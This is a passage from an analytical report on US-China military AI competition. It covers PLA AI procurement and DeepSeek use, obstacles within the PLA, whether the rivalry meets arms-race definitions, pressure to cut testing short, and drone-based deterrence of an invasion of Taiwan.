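Contracts are somewhat better evidence than requests, because they show that the PLA found a supplier and agreed to pay. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organizations in 2023 and 2024. Its purpose was to find out how far China had got with military-civil fusion, a policy of opening defence work to civilian companies and universities and moving their technology into the armed forces. Chinese leaders introduced the policy in 2007, and Xi has made it central to his defence policy.

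Of the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. The most successful of these companies was iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek. It won 20 contracts, including one for a speech translation system and one for decision support. But longtime partners of the PLA won the most contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, and the state-owned electronics group CETC won 90.

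| Type of supplier | Total value of contracts with a published price | Average contract | Share of recorded bids that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |

The similar success rates suggest that newer companies can compete for this work, which was rarely true of Chinese defence contracts in the past. The true rates are lower, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids. State-owned enterprises also won contracts that were more than four times as big on average. Private companies seem to supply many small pieces, while state-owned enterprises still build most of the bigger systems.

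McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether military-civil fusion led the PLA to turn to private companies. The PLA may simply have done so because those companies had better AI to sell. The researchers also relied on companies' own descriptions of their ownership, and some of the "private" ones almost certainly have ties to the state that they don't publicize.

The contracts with published prices totaled $535.5 million, less than three times the ceiling of the Pentagon's single agreement with Anthropic. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces, so these notices can cover only a small part of its spending on AI. The rest is probably in secret contracts or in the budgets for missiles, ships and aircraft. The trend may be more informative than the total, as the PLA published 1,249 of these notices between May and December 2024, a fifth more than the 1,039 it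 published in the same months of 2023.

### The September 2025 parade

On 3 September 2025 the PLA paraded through Beijing to mark the eightieth anniversary of Japan's surrender in the Second World War, and it gave drones a larger place than in any earlier parade. They included the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, and several new jet drones that appeared designed to fly alongside piloted fighters. The PLA also displayed uncrewed ship-based helicopters, uncrewed boats, four-legged robots, two types of very large uncrewed submarine, one of them close to 20 metres long, and anti-drone weapons such as lasers and microwave emitters.

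A parade can establish that a country has built a particular airframe or hull, and analysts can measure it in photographs to estimate its range and payload. The selection also reveals what Chinese leaders want Washington and Taipei to worry about. Officials said beforehand that all the equipment was in active service, but that does not establish how many of each system the PLA has.

Lorries carried the drones through the Beijing parade, so nobody could judge from it whether they can find a target, fly in formation or keep working when an enemy jams their signals. Those abilities depend on software, and if the PLA has had as much trouble with software as Replicator did, it has no reason to say so publicly.

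Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records give outsiders a little more information about the software. Reuters (2025) reviewed hundreds of these documents and found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that would recognize and track targets and work together with little human help. In November 2024 the PLA also asked for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied the robot dogs, or whether companies had built all the other products. Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep weapons under human control.

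### DeepSeek and other commercial models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a free language model that came close to the best American models at reasoning. Because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, the PLA can run them on its own closed networks without the company's cooperation, so a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic could not arise. The Communist Party also has ways to make a Chinese company cooperate.

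By March 2025, the PLA was already using DeepSeek for non-combat duties, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2025). By October, Reuters had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By then, the state-owned arms maker Norinco had also unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

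Some PLA experts imagine using DeepSeek at every stage from sensors to command, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025). Other Chinese institutions doubt that it is so useful. The security company Recorded Future (2025) found PLA patent applications for generative AI that would write intelligence reports and process satellite images. In a December 2024 application, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military language model on sources ranging from intercepted signals to spies' reports.

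Claims about performance need care. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the human figure allows only 17 seconds per scenario, which is too short for planning in any normal sense. A commander also needs to know which scenarios resemble the war he is about to fight, and that is harder than generating them quickly.

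Chinese military researchers have also used American models, mainly for distillation, in which engineers train a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's answers and sometimes its reasoning. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) drew on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, members of a PLA intelligence and cyberwarfare unit in Beijing said they could not trust a foreign model with classified work. They had GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it inside military networks.

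GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and was far behind the best models by the time the paper came out in 2025. Researchers who publish openly may be well behind colleagues who don't, so the model's age is weak evidence of what the PLA can do. Distillation may matter more on the battlefield than in the office. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used it to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which could then analyse video and help choose targets after losing contact with its operator. Reuters also described a 2026 study in which the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on field equipment in a simulated naval operation. Reuters did not say whether the larger models in these two cases were American.

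A distilled model acquires only some of its teacher model's abilities. This seriously limits a system that has to advise a general on an unfamiliar crisis, but it matters much less for a drone that has to tell a landing craft from a fishing boat.

### What Chinese experts think is wrong

Most of the Chinese writers Bresnick studied thought the United States was ahead in military AI, while American officials often worry that China is. He read 130 Chinese journal articles on the subject from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA institutions or the defence industry had produced 36 of these. A group at Tsinghua University wrote that China's use of AI in its forces was "still in its infancy".

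Several authors complained about the PLA's data. The PLA kept some records on paper, its services did not share what they had, and it had no recent combat to draw on. Exercises lacked the scale and intensity of a real war, so a model trained on them might fail in one. Other authors criticized the quality of Chinese sensors, especially underwater ones, and said that data links could not carry enough video or survive jamming.

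Testing and trust caused as much concern. The PLA lacked common standards for testing AI weapons, and no one could test them in every situation a war might bring. Authors feared that commanders would distrust a model that could not explain its advice, or trust it too much and escalate a conflict by mistake. American officers have made nearly all the same complaints about their own systems.

These articles are now four to six years old, and some of the writers had no access to secret programmes. Others may have left things out for fear of the censors, or exaggerated a weakness to win funding for their own field. Still, they were writing for Chinese colleagues who would have noticed gross errors.

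Some of these obstacles have since become smaller. The description of AI as limited to narrow tasks and unable to reason was fair in 2021 but is no longer true. The Pentagon told Congress that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with American ones during 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2025). Newer models also need fewer labelled examples to learn a new task, which helps a military that is short of combat data. China had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance by the end of 2024, and it has begun launching large communications constellations that should give its forces more links and make those links harder to cut. Drones that carry their own models can operate without a link for part of a mission.

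The PLA has no combat data and is trying to make up for this with simulation. The Department of Defense reports that the PLA trains special units to imitate American equipment and tactics, and is almost certainly adding AI to its war games. But a simulated American force behaves as Chinese officers believe Americans behave, so a model trained on the simulation will learn any mistakes in those beliefs.

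There is little sign that testing has improved. Contracts that run for three to six months leave hardly any time for it, much like Hegseth's 30-day rule. In *Peace Disease*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) expect the PLA to have serious trouble in wartime with targets it has not planned for, which is the task it wants AI to help with. They relied partly on interviews with American, Taiwanese and other personnel who have dealt directly with the PLA, and they were looking for weaknesses, so their account emphasizes them.

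Another weakness concerns the officers who would use the software. Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA wants decision support systems partly because its leaders do not trust their officers' judgement. Software might help average officers reach reasonable decisions faster, but they would still have to notice when it is wrong, which takes the judgement their leaders think they lack.

### What the purges may change

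Xi has been removing senior officers since 2023, mostly on charges of corruption. Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, probably over bribery in weapons buying, which he used to oversee. In October 2025 the party expelled nine generals, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, another vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left only Xi and one general from the seven-man commission formed in 2022. Zhang and Liu were among the last senior Chinese officers with combat experience.

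The purges could slow AI adoption. Zhang had run weapons buying before Li did, so the investigations reach far into the offices that would approve new systems. Officials who have watched two former chiefs fall may avoid approving anything unusual, and officers may hesitate to report that an expensive system has failed. Jones and colleagues doubt that Xi is replacing the purged commanders with better ones, and suspect he may care more about loyalty.

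The corruption is a problem for AI because it falsifies the data that models learn from. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, invented maintenance records and false reports of proficiency. A model trained on such records will overestimate how many missiles work and how well their crews can fire them, and its estimates will look more precise than the original records did.

China's divided command may waste some of the time that AI saves. Units have both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the party. If software produces a target in one minute and the two officers then take twenty to agree on it, a faster model will not help much. Party leaders regard the arrangement as a strength, and the purges make them unlikely to loosen it.

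The purges may help China develop military AI by breaking up cosy arrangements between officers and state-owned arms makers, which would make room for the newer companies in the CSET data. A leader who distrusts his generals may also be keener on software that lets Beijing see and direct more of a battle.

So far the PLA has kept modernizing through the upheaval. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) summarizes the Pentagon's findings as both disruption and progress, with China still advancing towards its 2027 goals for a war over Taiwan. But the Pentagon's report mainly covers 2024, and both CSET collections end in December 2024, before the purge reached the top of the Central Military Commission.

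## Is this an arms race?

The Pentagon and the PLA each prepare for war with the other and buy many of the same tools, so politicians and journalists usually call their competition an AI arms race. Political scientists use the term more strictly. By one common test, the US defence budget was growing at close to the pace of an arms race in 2026, but China's was not. Competition with China was also not the only motive, since much of the new American interest in drones came from the war in Ukraine. Spending on military AI itself is harder to judge because neither government publishes a reliable figure.

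### Wallace's test

The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a test for an arms race in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). It requires that both states' military spending grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than events at home. The two states must also be roughly comparable in strength, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other.

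Wallace took growth in military spending of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, as normal. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about 14 years at 5 per cent growth, seven years at 10 per cent and three years at 25 per cent. By this standard, a state that buys new weapons to keep up with a particular enemy is in an arms race only if it does so unusually fast. Other scholars use different thresholds, and some give none.

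### How a build-up levels off or runs away

Some build-ups stop by themselves and others don't. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, tried to explain the difference with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. For the first side, k measures how strongly it reacts to the second side's arms, a measures how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g covers everything else that makes it arm, such as an old grievance or a different enemy. The corresponding numbers for the second side are l, b and h.

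The build-up settles at a fixed level if ab is greater than kl, meaning that the restraint from cost outweighs the two sides' reactions to each other. If the sides are identical, with a and b both 0.5 and g and h both 1, their arms levels are always equal and each equation reduces to dx/dt = (k − 0.5)x + 1. Growth stops when the right-hand side reaches zero, at x = 1 ÷ (0.5 − k). The final level is 5 if k is 0.3, and 20 if k is 0.45. If k is 0.6, each side adds more in response to its rival than cost makes it cut, so growth never stops.

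If both sides start with nothing and one unit of time is a year, their arms grow like this:

| Strength of reaction (k) | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.45 | 1.9 | 7.9 | 15.5 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 17.2 | 190.9 | None |

After two years the three cases look much alike, especially to a government with poor intelligence about its rival. A very large build-up can also be stable. Raising k by half, from 0.3 to 0.45, makes the final level four times as high but does not start a runaway race.

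Richardson found that the spending of the European alliances before 1914 fitted his equations well, though he had only a few years of figures. Nobody has estimated k, the strength of a country's reaction to its rival's arms, for military AI, and real governments don't react as mechanically as the equations assume. But the distinction between k and g, the motives that don't depend on the rival's arms, is still useful in 2026, because two countries can both arm quickly mostly for reasons that belong in g.

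### Scharre's case against the phrase

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applied Wallace's test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. He accepted that the United States and China were arguably comparable and interdependent enough to meet it, but thought their military spending on AI clearly fell short. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies spent far more on AI, but mostly not on weapons.

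Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI took up roughly 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He prefers to call the contest an "adoption competition". He thinks finding the best ways to use a technology matters more than having it first or having the best version.

AI spending can grow quickly while remaining a small share of the budget. One per cent of the 2025 budget was around $9 billion, so Scharre's two figures imply that AI spending grew by about 12 per cent a year before inflation. This rate is rough, and the two estimates may not count the same things. Wallace's threshold applies to total military spending, and spending on any new technology grows quickly at first because it starts from almost nothing.

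The bigger difficulty is that spending may be the wrong thing to measure. Scharre himself cites poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. Both sides ended up with a weapon that increased their soldiers' suffering and gave neither much advantage. Gas was a tiny part of their spending, so a test based on budgets would have missed it. Software costs even less to copy, so two armed forces could make war more dangerous for both without an unusual rise in spending.

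### The $54.6 billion request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for up to $54.6 billion for DAWG, its group for drones and autonomy, in the fiscal year that began on 1 October. DAWG had received $225.9 million the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), so the request was about 240 times as large. On its face, this increase is the best evidence yet that Scharre's argument is out of date.

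DAWG's request is less dramatic than it looks, because it made up about 3.6 per cent of the total $1.5 trillion defence request. Some reports wrongly give 15 per cent, perhaps because that is roughly DAWG's share of the $350 billion that was requested in a separate bill.

Much of the increase also comes from gathering existing drone programmes under one heading. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that the drone money was all for "existing systems and technologies" and that the armed services would carry out many of the programmes themselves. The Pentagon had already requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, nearly all of it outside DAWG.

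DAWG might also have several years to spend the money. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*, Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, said that DAWG's part of the $350 billion was meant to cover five years. That would be about $11 billion a year, less than the Pentagon sought for all autonomous systems in 2026, though the two budget categories may not cover the same programmes. Harrison thought the Pentagon could accept $10 billion for the first year and "not really change their plan at all".

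Congress seems unlikely to provide even that much soon. All but $1 billion of DAWG's request depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass a budget bill without opposition votes if nearly all its own members support it.

| Stage | Money for DAWG |
|---|---|
| Received in fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Requested for fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion |
| Part of the request that relied on reconciliation | $53.6 billion |
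| House appropriators' bill, June 2026 | $1 billion |
| Senate appropriators' draft, November 2026 | An additional $3 billion |

The June figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, describes the extra $3 billion, spread across the armed services, as a way to move drone work into the ordinary annual budget. Even if the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion, DAWG would get about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon requested, though that would still be nearly 18 times its 2026 budget.

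Neither figure had become law by the end of November. The Senate Appropriations Committee had yet to debate and amend its 15 November draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026). House Republicans told Santaliz (2026), in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, that the $350 billion bill had no chance of passing without spending cuts. Senate leaders kept it as an option, but Democrats take control of the House in January and will almost certainly block it.

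Meanwhile, the government was running on temporary funding that would expire on 11 December. Trapnell (2026) reported on 30 November, in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, that neither chamber had finished its annual spending bills and that the most likely outcome was another stopgap until February or March. A stopgap normally continues spending at existing levels, so unless Congress made an exception for DAWG, the group would start 2027 with money at roughly the old rate.

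### Total spending on both sides

Wallace's test concerns whole defence budgets, and the American one is growing fast even without the $350 billion. The committees approved an ordinary budget of about $1.1 trillion. According to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026), that is $91 billion more than everything Congress provided for fiscal 2026, a rise of about 9 per cent before inflation. The full $1.5 trillion would have been a rise of more than 40 per cent.

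The increase in fiscal 2026 was probably larger. The ordinary budget barely grew that year, but a July 2025 reconciliation bill added around $152 billion and raised the total by more than 15 per cent. If Congress passes the 2027 bills as they stand, the United States will have had one year clearly above Wallace's threshold and another somewhat below it after inflation.

That growth is in what Congress has allowed the Pentagon to spend, and actual spending is rising more slowly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the Pentagon for having committed only half of the money almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation bill passed. It also puts the 2027 budget, the largest annual defence budget in US history, at 3.22 per cent of national income. That is well below the Cold War average, so by that measure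 defence spending is not straining the US economy.

China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025 and by 7 per cent in 2026, to about $277 billion. Prices in China have hardly risen in these years, so nearly all of this growth is real. The budget is growing faster than Wallace's normal rate and faster than the Chinese economy, but too slowly to count as an arms race.

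China's official budget also omits some military spending. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that the true total was 40 to 90 per cent higher. If the omitted spending has been growing faster than the published budget, total growth could be above 10 per cent without outsiders knowing.

The timing does not fit a race very well either. China's official defence budget grew by more than 10 per cent in most years from 1989 to 2015. American defence spending was falling for part of that period, after 2010. When American spending jumped in 2026, the growth of China's budget had already slowed.

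China does not publish how much of its military spending goes to AI, and nobody outside its government knows. The AI contracts with published prices that CSET's researchers collected for 2023 and 2024 add up to about 0.1 per cent of the official military budget for those years, but this total excludes secret contracts and the AI inside larger weapons. American estimates have similar but smaller gaps, so a comparison of the two countries' AI spending would rely on a poor estimate for the United States and a guess for China.

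### Who is reacting to whom?

Fast growth counts as an arms race only if the rivalry causes it. Officials' stated reasons for their programmes are imperfect evidence of the cause, since a budget official will mention whichever threat Congress fears most. Those reasons are still informative when they concern something other than the obvious rival.

| Programme | Reasons tied to the rival | Other reasons |
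|---|---|---|
| Third Offset (2014) | Chinese missiles that could reach US bases and carriers | Russian missiles |
| Project Maven (2017) | Staying ahead of capable competitors | Too much drone video from Iraq and Syria |
| Replicator (2023) | China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people | Slow Pentagon buying |
| DAWG's 2027 request | Little in the officials' briefing | Drone warfare in Ukraine and the Middle East |
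| PLA decision support | Countering American strength at sea and in space | Distrust of the PLA's own officers |
| PLA deepfake equipment | Influencing foreign audiences | Use in Tibet |

Replicator is the clearest example of the United States reacting to China, because Kathleen Hicks named China when she announced it. But when officials presented the much larger 2027 request, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney justified the drone spending by citing Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and on a large scale. Attacks on American bases and flights of unidentified drones over military sites at home added to the demand. Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy called for winning a race but named no opponent.

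The Senate appropriators justified their whole bill by citing the combined threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They also said the military operations of 2026 had exposed how few munitions the United States keeps. A smaller reconciliation bill that Republicans considered in the summer was mainly meant to replace weapons used against Iran. This spending would make sense even if China stopped building weapons, so in Richardson's equations it belongs in the constant term, g.

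The best evidence that China is reacting to the United States is fairly old. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, found in 2017 that Chinese officers had developed much of their early thinking about AI by studying American programmes, especially the Third Offset. They had also been struck when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

The later rush to DeepSeek had a different trigger. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a good model for free, and PLA units began using its models within weeks, as did offices around the world. The PLA probably wanted to keep up with the Americans, but any large organization would have had good reason to use free software of that quality.

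Other countries' wars can lead two rivals to arm at the same time even if neither is watching the other. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI and probably speed up the competition between great powers. They describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already exchanging what they learn. If American and Chinese officers both study the war in Ukraine and conclude that they need more drones, their purchases will rise together, which would look like a race to anyone who saw only the budgets.

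Domestic politics can also slow a build-up. Byron Callan, an analyst at Capital Alpha Partners, observed that programmes like DAWG's employ few voters, while members of Congress protect the production lines in their states. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in June that if reconciliation failed, the Pentagon might have to give up some of its most expensive weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones. Richardson's a represents this kind of restraint, which in 2026 kept most of the requested drone money out of the committees' bills.

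The evidence as a whole suggests that the two countries' military AI programs are partly a reaction to each other. Without the rivalry, American planners might still have wanted cheap drones after watching the war in Ukraine, but they would have less need for ones that can cross the Pacific or survive Chinese jamming. China would probably still want AI to modernize an inexperienced force, but it would have less reason to practise finding American tankers and destroyers.

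### Pressure to shorten testing

Scharre thinks the more immediate danger is that armed forces will use AI before they have tested it properly, because they fear being second. Hegseth's January strategy, with its 30-day rule for adopting new models, illustrates this danger well.

The Pentagon's testing was weak before the rush began. In a 2019 study that Congress had ordered, RAND researchers found it "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half. He cited duplication and cost, so the cut is weak evidence of racing, but it left fewer people to check a growing number of systems.

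Armed forces also cut corners without pressure from a rival. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift, but carried out only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 an Osprey entered that condition and crashed, killing 19 people. The programme's manager later said a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

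The Osprey case makes it harder to blame the competition with China for every untested model. It also shows how much damage ordinary deadlines can do, and a sense of racing would add to the pressure. Commanders are used to some risk, so a new system that occasionally kills its own side may not seem unusual enough to stop. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, almost a third of all deaths in the forces.

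The short deadlines in PLA contracts suggest similar pressure in China, though many of the contracts are for small experiments that may never reach a combat unit.

Both armed forces have a strong reason to test, because a weapon that fails in battle or attacks its own side is worse than useless. This gives Scharre some hope of restraint. The incentive works best for faults that appear in training, and much less well for those that appear only when an enemy tries to deceive a target-finding model. No public evidence yet links a serious accident in either country to an AI system fielded early to get ahead of the other.

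### Race, security dilemma or parallel modernization?

People who call this a race can point to the American budget and to statements by Hegseth and Chinese officers such as Liu Guozhi. But the Chinese budget has not accelerated, and most of the unusually large American request for drones has not become law.

"Parallel modernization" describes the office software, translation tools and many of the small drones better than "arms race" does. Dozens of countries are buying these because they are useful and increasingly cheap. But the term does not explain systems designed for one particular war. China's search for weak points in an American fleet and the US Replicator program, which is meant to counter China's greater numbers, both depend on the other side's plans.

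Scharre's preferred term, the security dilemma, covers these cases better. It does not require abnormal spending, and it includes harm that doesn't appear in budgets, such as each side giving up human control because it expects the other to. As Charles Glaser pointed out in 1997, making a rival less secure can be worthwhile because it can deter an attack. It is a mistake if the rival's response leaves the first state no safer, or worse off.

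"Security dilemma" describes the AI programmes better than "arms race" does, but it fits imperfectly because a pure security dilemma involves two states that both want only to be safe. Beijing wants control of Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, so some of Washington's fears about Chinese aims are accurate. Chinese leaders regard Taiwan as part of their country and American arms sales there as the provocation. Better information about each other's intentions would not remove this conflict.

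Beijing denies that it is racing. In a paper submitted to the United Nations in December 2021, China urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and its officials regularly say that China will not join an arms race. They say the same about nuclear weapons, although by the Pentagon's count China has roughly tripled its warheads since 2020, so the steady official budget is better evidence for the denial than these statements.

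### Can talk of a race start one?

Scharre advised American officials to stop speaking of an AI arms race, because a rival that hears such talk may cut its own testing short to avoid losing. Such talk can also be self-fulfilling. If an American official says the country must win, Chinese planners may conclude that Washington wants a decisive advantage and speed up their programmes. American intelligence then notices the change, which makes the official's warning look correct.

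Something like this happened with missiles. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 it was clear that the Soviets had only a handful of missiles able to reach the United States, but the Americans still built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force and passed the American total around 1970. It also had other reasons, including its humiliation over Cuba in 1962, so the false alarm was at most part of the cause.

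Talk of a race also affects the rules for civilian AI. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Its supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it, but the ban never became law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies make the same argument. OpenAI, for instance, warned the government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

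Abiri considers it a mistake to give up safeguards for a lead in AI, even for a country that cares only about winning. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that permanently drops its safeguards gains a lead of perhaps a few months. His argument is about regulation in general, however, and a short lead could matter more to an air force on the eve of a war than to a company.

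Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the argument to AI far more capable than people. They judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but fear that an American sprint could push it to start.

Words may not have so much influence. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, well before American leaders made winning an AI race official policy. Chinese planners can also see American drones, chips and budgets, and would presumably react to those even if officials in Washington said nothing. China's defence budget is weak evidence on this question. Two months after Hegseth's memorandum, Beijing announced slightly slower growth in defence spending than the year before, but that budget was probably complete before he wrote the memorandum, and it gives no information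 about AI.

The effect on each country's own officials is easier to see. Scharre acknowledges that American leaders use urgent language partly to move a slow bureaucracy. The January strategy openly did this by listing testing among the possible obstacles to speed. Such an order can change what programme managers do even if they do not believe that China is ahead.

### Do arms races lead to war?

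Wallace devised his test to find out whether disputes that follow an arms race are more likely to end in war. He studied 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only three of the other 71.

Critics soon pointed out that Wallace had counted many pairs of countries within the two world wars as separate cases, so a few enormous wars produced most of his result. In 1983 the American political scientist Paul Diehl counted differently and used another measure of military build-up. He found that only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that most of the wars did not follow one.

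Later studies mostly reached conclusions between the two. In the 1990s and 2000s, Susan Sample found that before 1945 build-ups made disputes between major powers more likely to end in war, but that the connection largely disappeared afterwards. Nuclear weapons are one likely reason. The American and Soviet build-up was among the largest in history and did not end in a war between them. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl argued in 2011 that much depends on the rivalry in which a race takes place, because long-standing rivals are more likely both to race and to fight.

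Cause and effect are hard to separate because states arm when they expect a war, so a build-up may be a symptom of danger as well as a source of it. If it is a symptom, stopping it would do little unless the underlying dispute also eased. The historical record gives no good reason to think buying AI will by itself cause a war between the United States and China, but it covers few pairs of nuclear powers and none that were arming with software.

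Software could worsen an old cause of war, disagreement between governments about who would win. Governments can count each other's ships and aircraft, and the weaker side may decide to back down. Scharre told Rodriguez that there is no comparable way, short of fighting, to tell whose program for controlling a drone swarm is better. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win, particularly if they overrate their own AI.

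He also thought AI could have the opposite effect by making it harder to gather an army in secret. American intelligence agencies saw Russia preparing to invade Ukraine in 2022 and shared the evidence with European governments before the attack. The warning helped Ukraine's supporters prepare, but Russia still invaded.

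## How is AI meant to deter a war over Taiwan?

The United States and Taiwan hope to deter an invasion mainly by denial. Thousands of cheap drones that can find ships without a pilot would sink or delay the Chinese fleet before it could land an army. China hopes its own missiles, drones and targeting software will deter the United States from intervening. The American idea is sound in principle, but neither Taiwan nor the United States has enough of the right drones yet. Chinese leaders also can't see the software these drones need, which makes it a poor deterrent.

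### Why the crossing is the weak point

The Taiwan Strait is about 170 kilometres wide. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, cites an estimate that China's navy could land 19,000 troops in one trip. The Allies landed 156,000 in Normandy on the first day of the 1944 invasion. China would also use civilian ships, but these would be easy targets until its troops controlled the landing area.

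The landing ships would therefore have to cross many times, so early losses would do the most harm. Suppose a ship carries 500 soldiers at a time and is due to make five crossings. Sinking it on the way out on the first crossing would leave 2,500 soldiers without transport, compared with 500 on the last. Damage that keeps a ship in port for several days could upset the timetable almost as badly, so the defender does not have to destroy the whole fleet.

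Mines and missiles can do much to deter an invasion, and American analysts have urged Taiwan since 2008 to buy large numbers of small, mobile weapons. Taiwan has often preferred submarines and fighter jets. Drones would add many more weapons at a lower price, but Chinese jamming would cut most links between drones and their pilots, so the drones would need AI to operate on their own.

### The hellscape and what it needs

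By August 2023, American officers in the Pacific were using the word "hellscape" for the idea of slowing a Chinese invasion of Taiwan with drones. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander there, made the word famous in June 2024, when he said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape". He said the drones would make the invaders "utterly miserable" and buy time for other American forces to arrive.

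Pettyjohn and Campbell worked the idea out as a plan for Taiwan's own forces, with four layers of attack.

| Distance from Taiwan | Main weapons | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | Long-range attack drones, drone boats, underwater drones, some cruise missiles | Damage ships, scatter the fleet and use up its defensive missiles |
| 40 to 5 km | Sea mines, many of them from drones; medium-range attack drones | Slow the landing craft and force them into predictable lanes |
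| 5 km to the shore | Small drones, rockets, short-range missiles | Destroy landing craft within sight, during a run of about ten minutes |
| The beach | Mines, small drones, anti-tank missiles | Stop the surviving troops from moving inland |

In the outer layer, a headquarters would need only the fleet's rough position and heading. Each drone would follow a stored route to that area, switch on its sensor and attack a ship it found. Ukrainian drones mostly use cameras for the last stretch, but Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that this would work at sea, so the drones would need small radars, which would raise their price. Near the shore, a soldier could select a landing craft on a screen, and the drone would keep flying toward it even if jamming cut the link.

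This is a much cruder use of AI than Maven. Pettyjohn and Campbell would have the outer weapons attack any ship they meet rather than pick out the most valuable ones. That makes the weapons harder to jam, but the strait is one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, so Taiwan would have to be sure that neutral ships had left before it launched. China could exploit any hesitation by starting an invasion under cover of an exercise.

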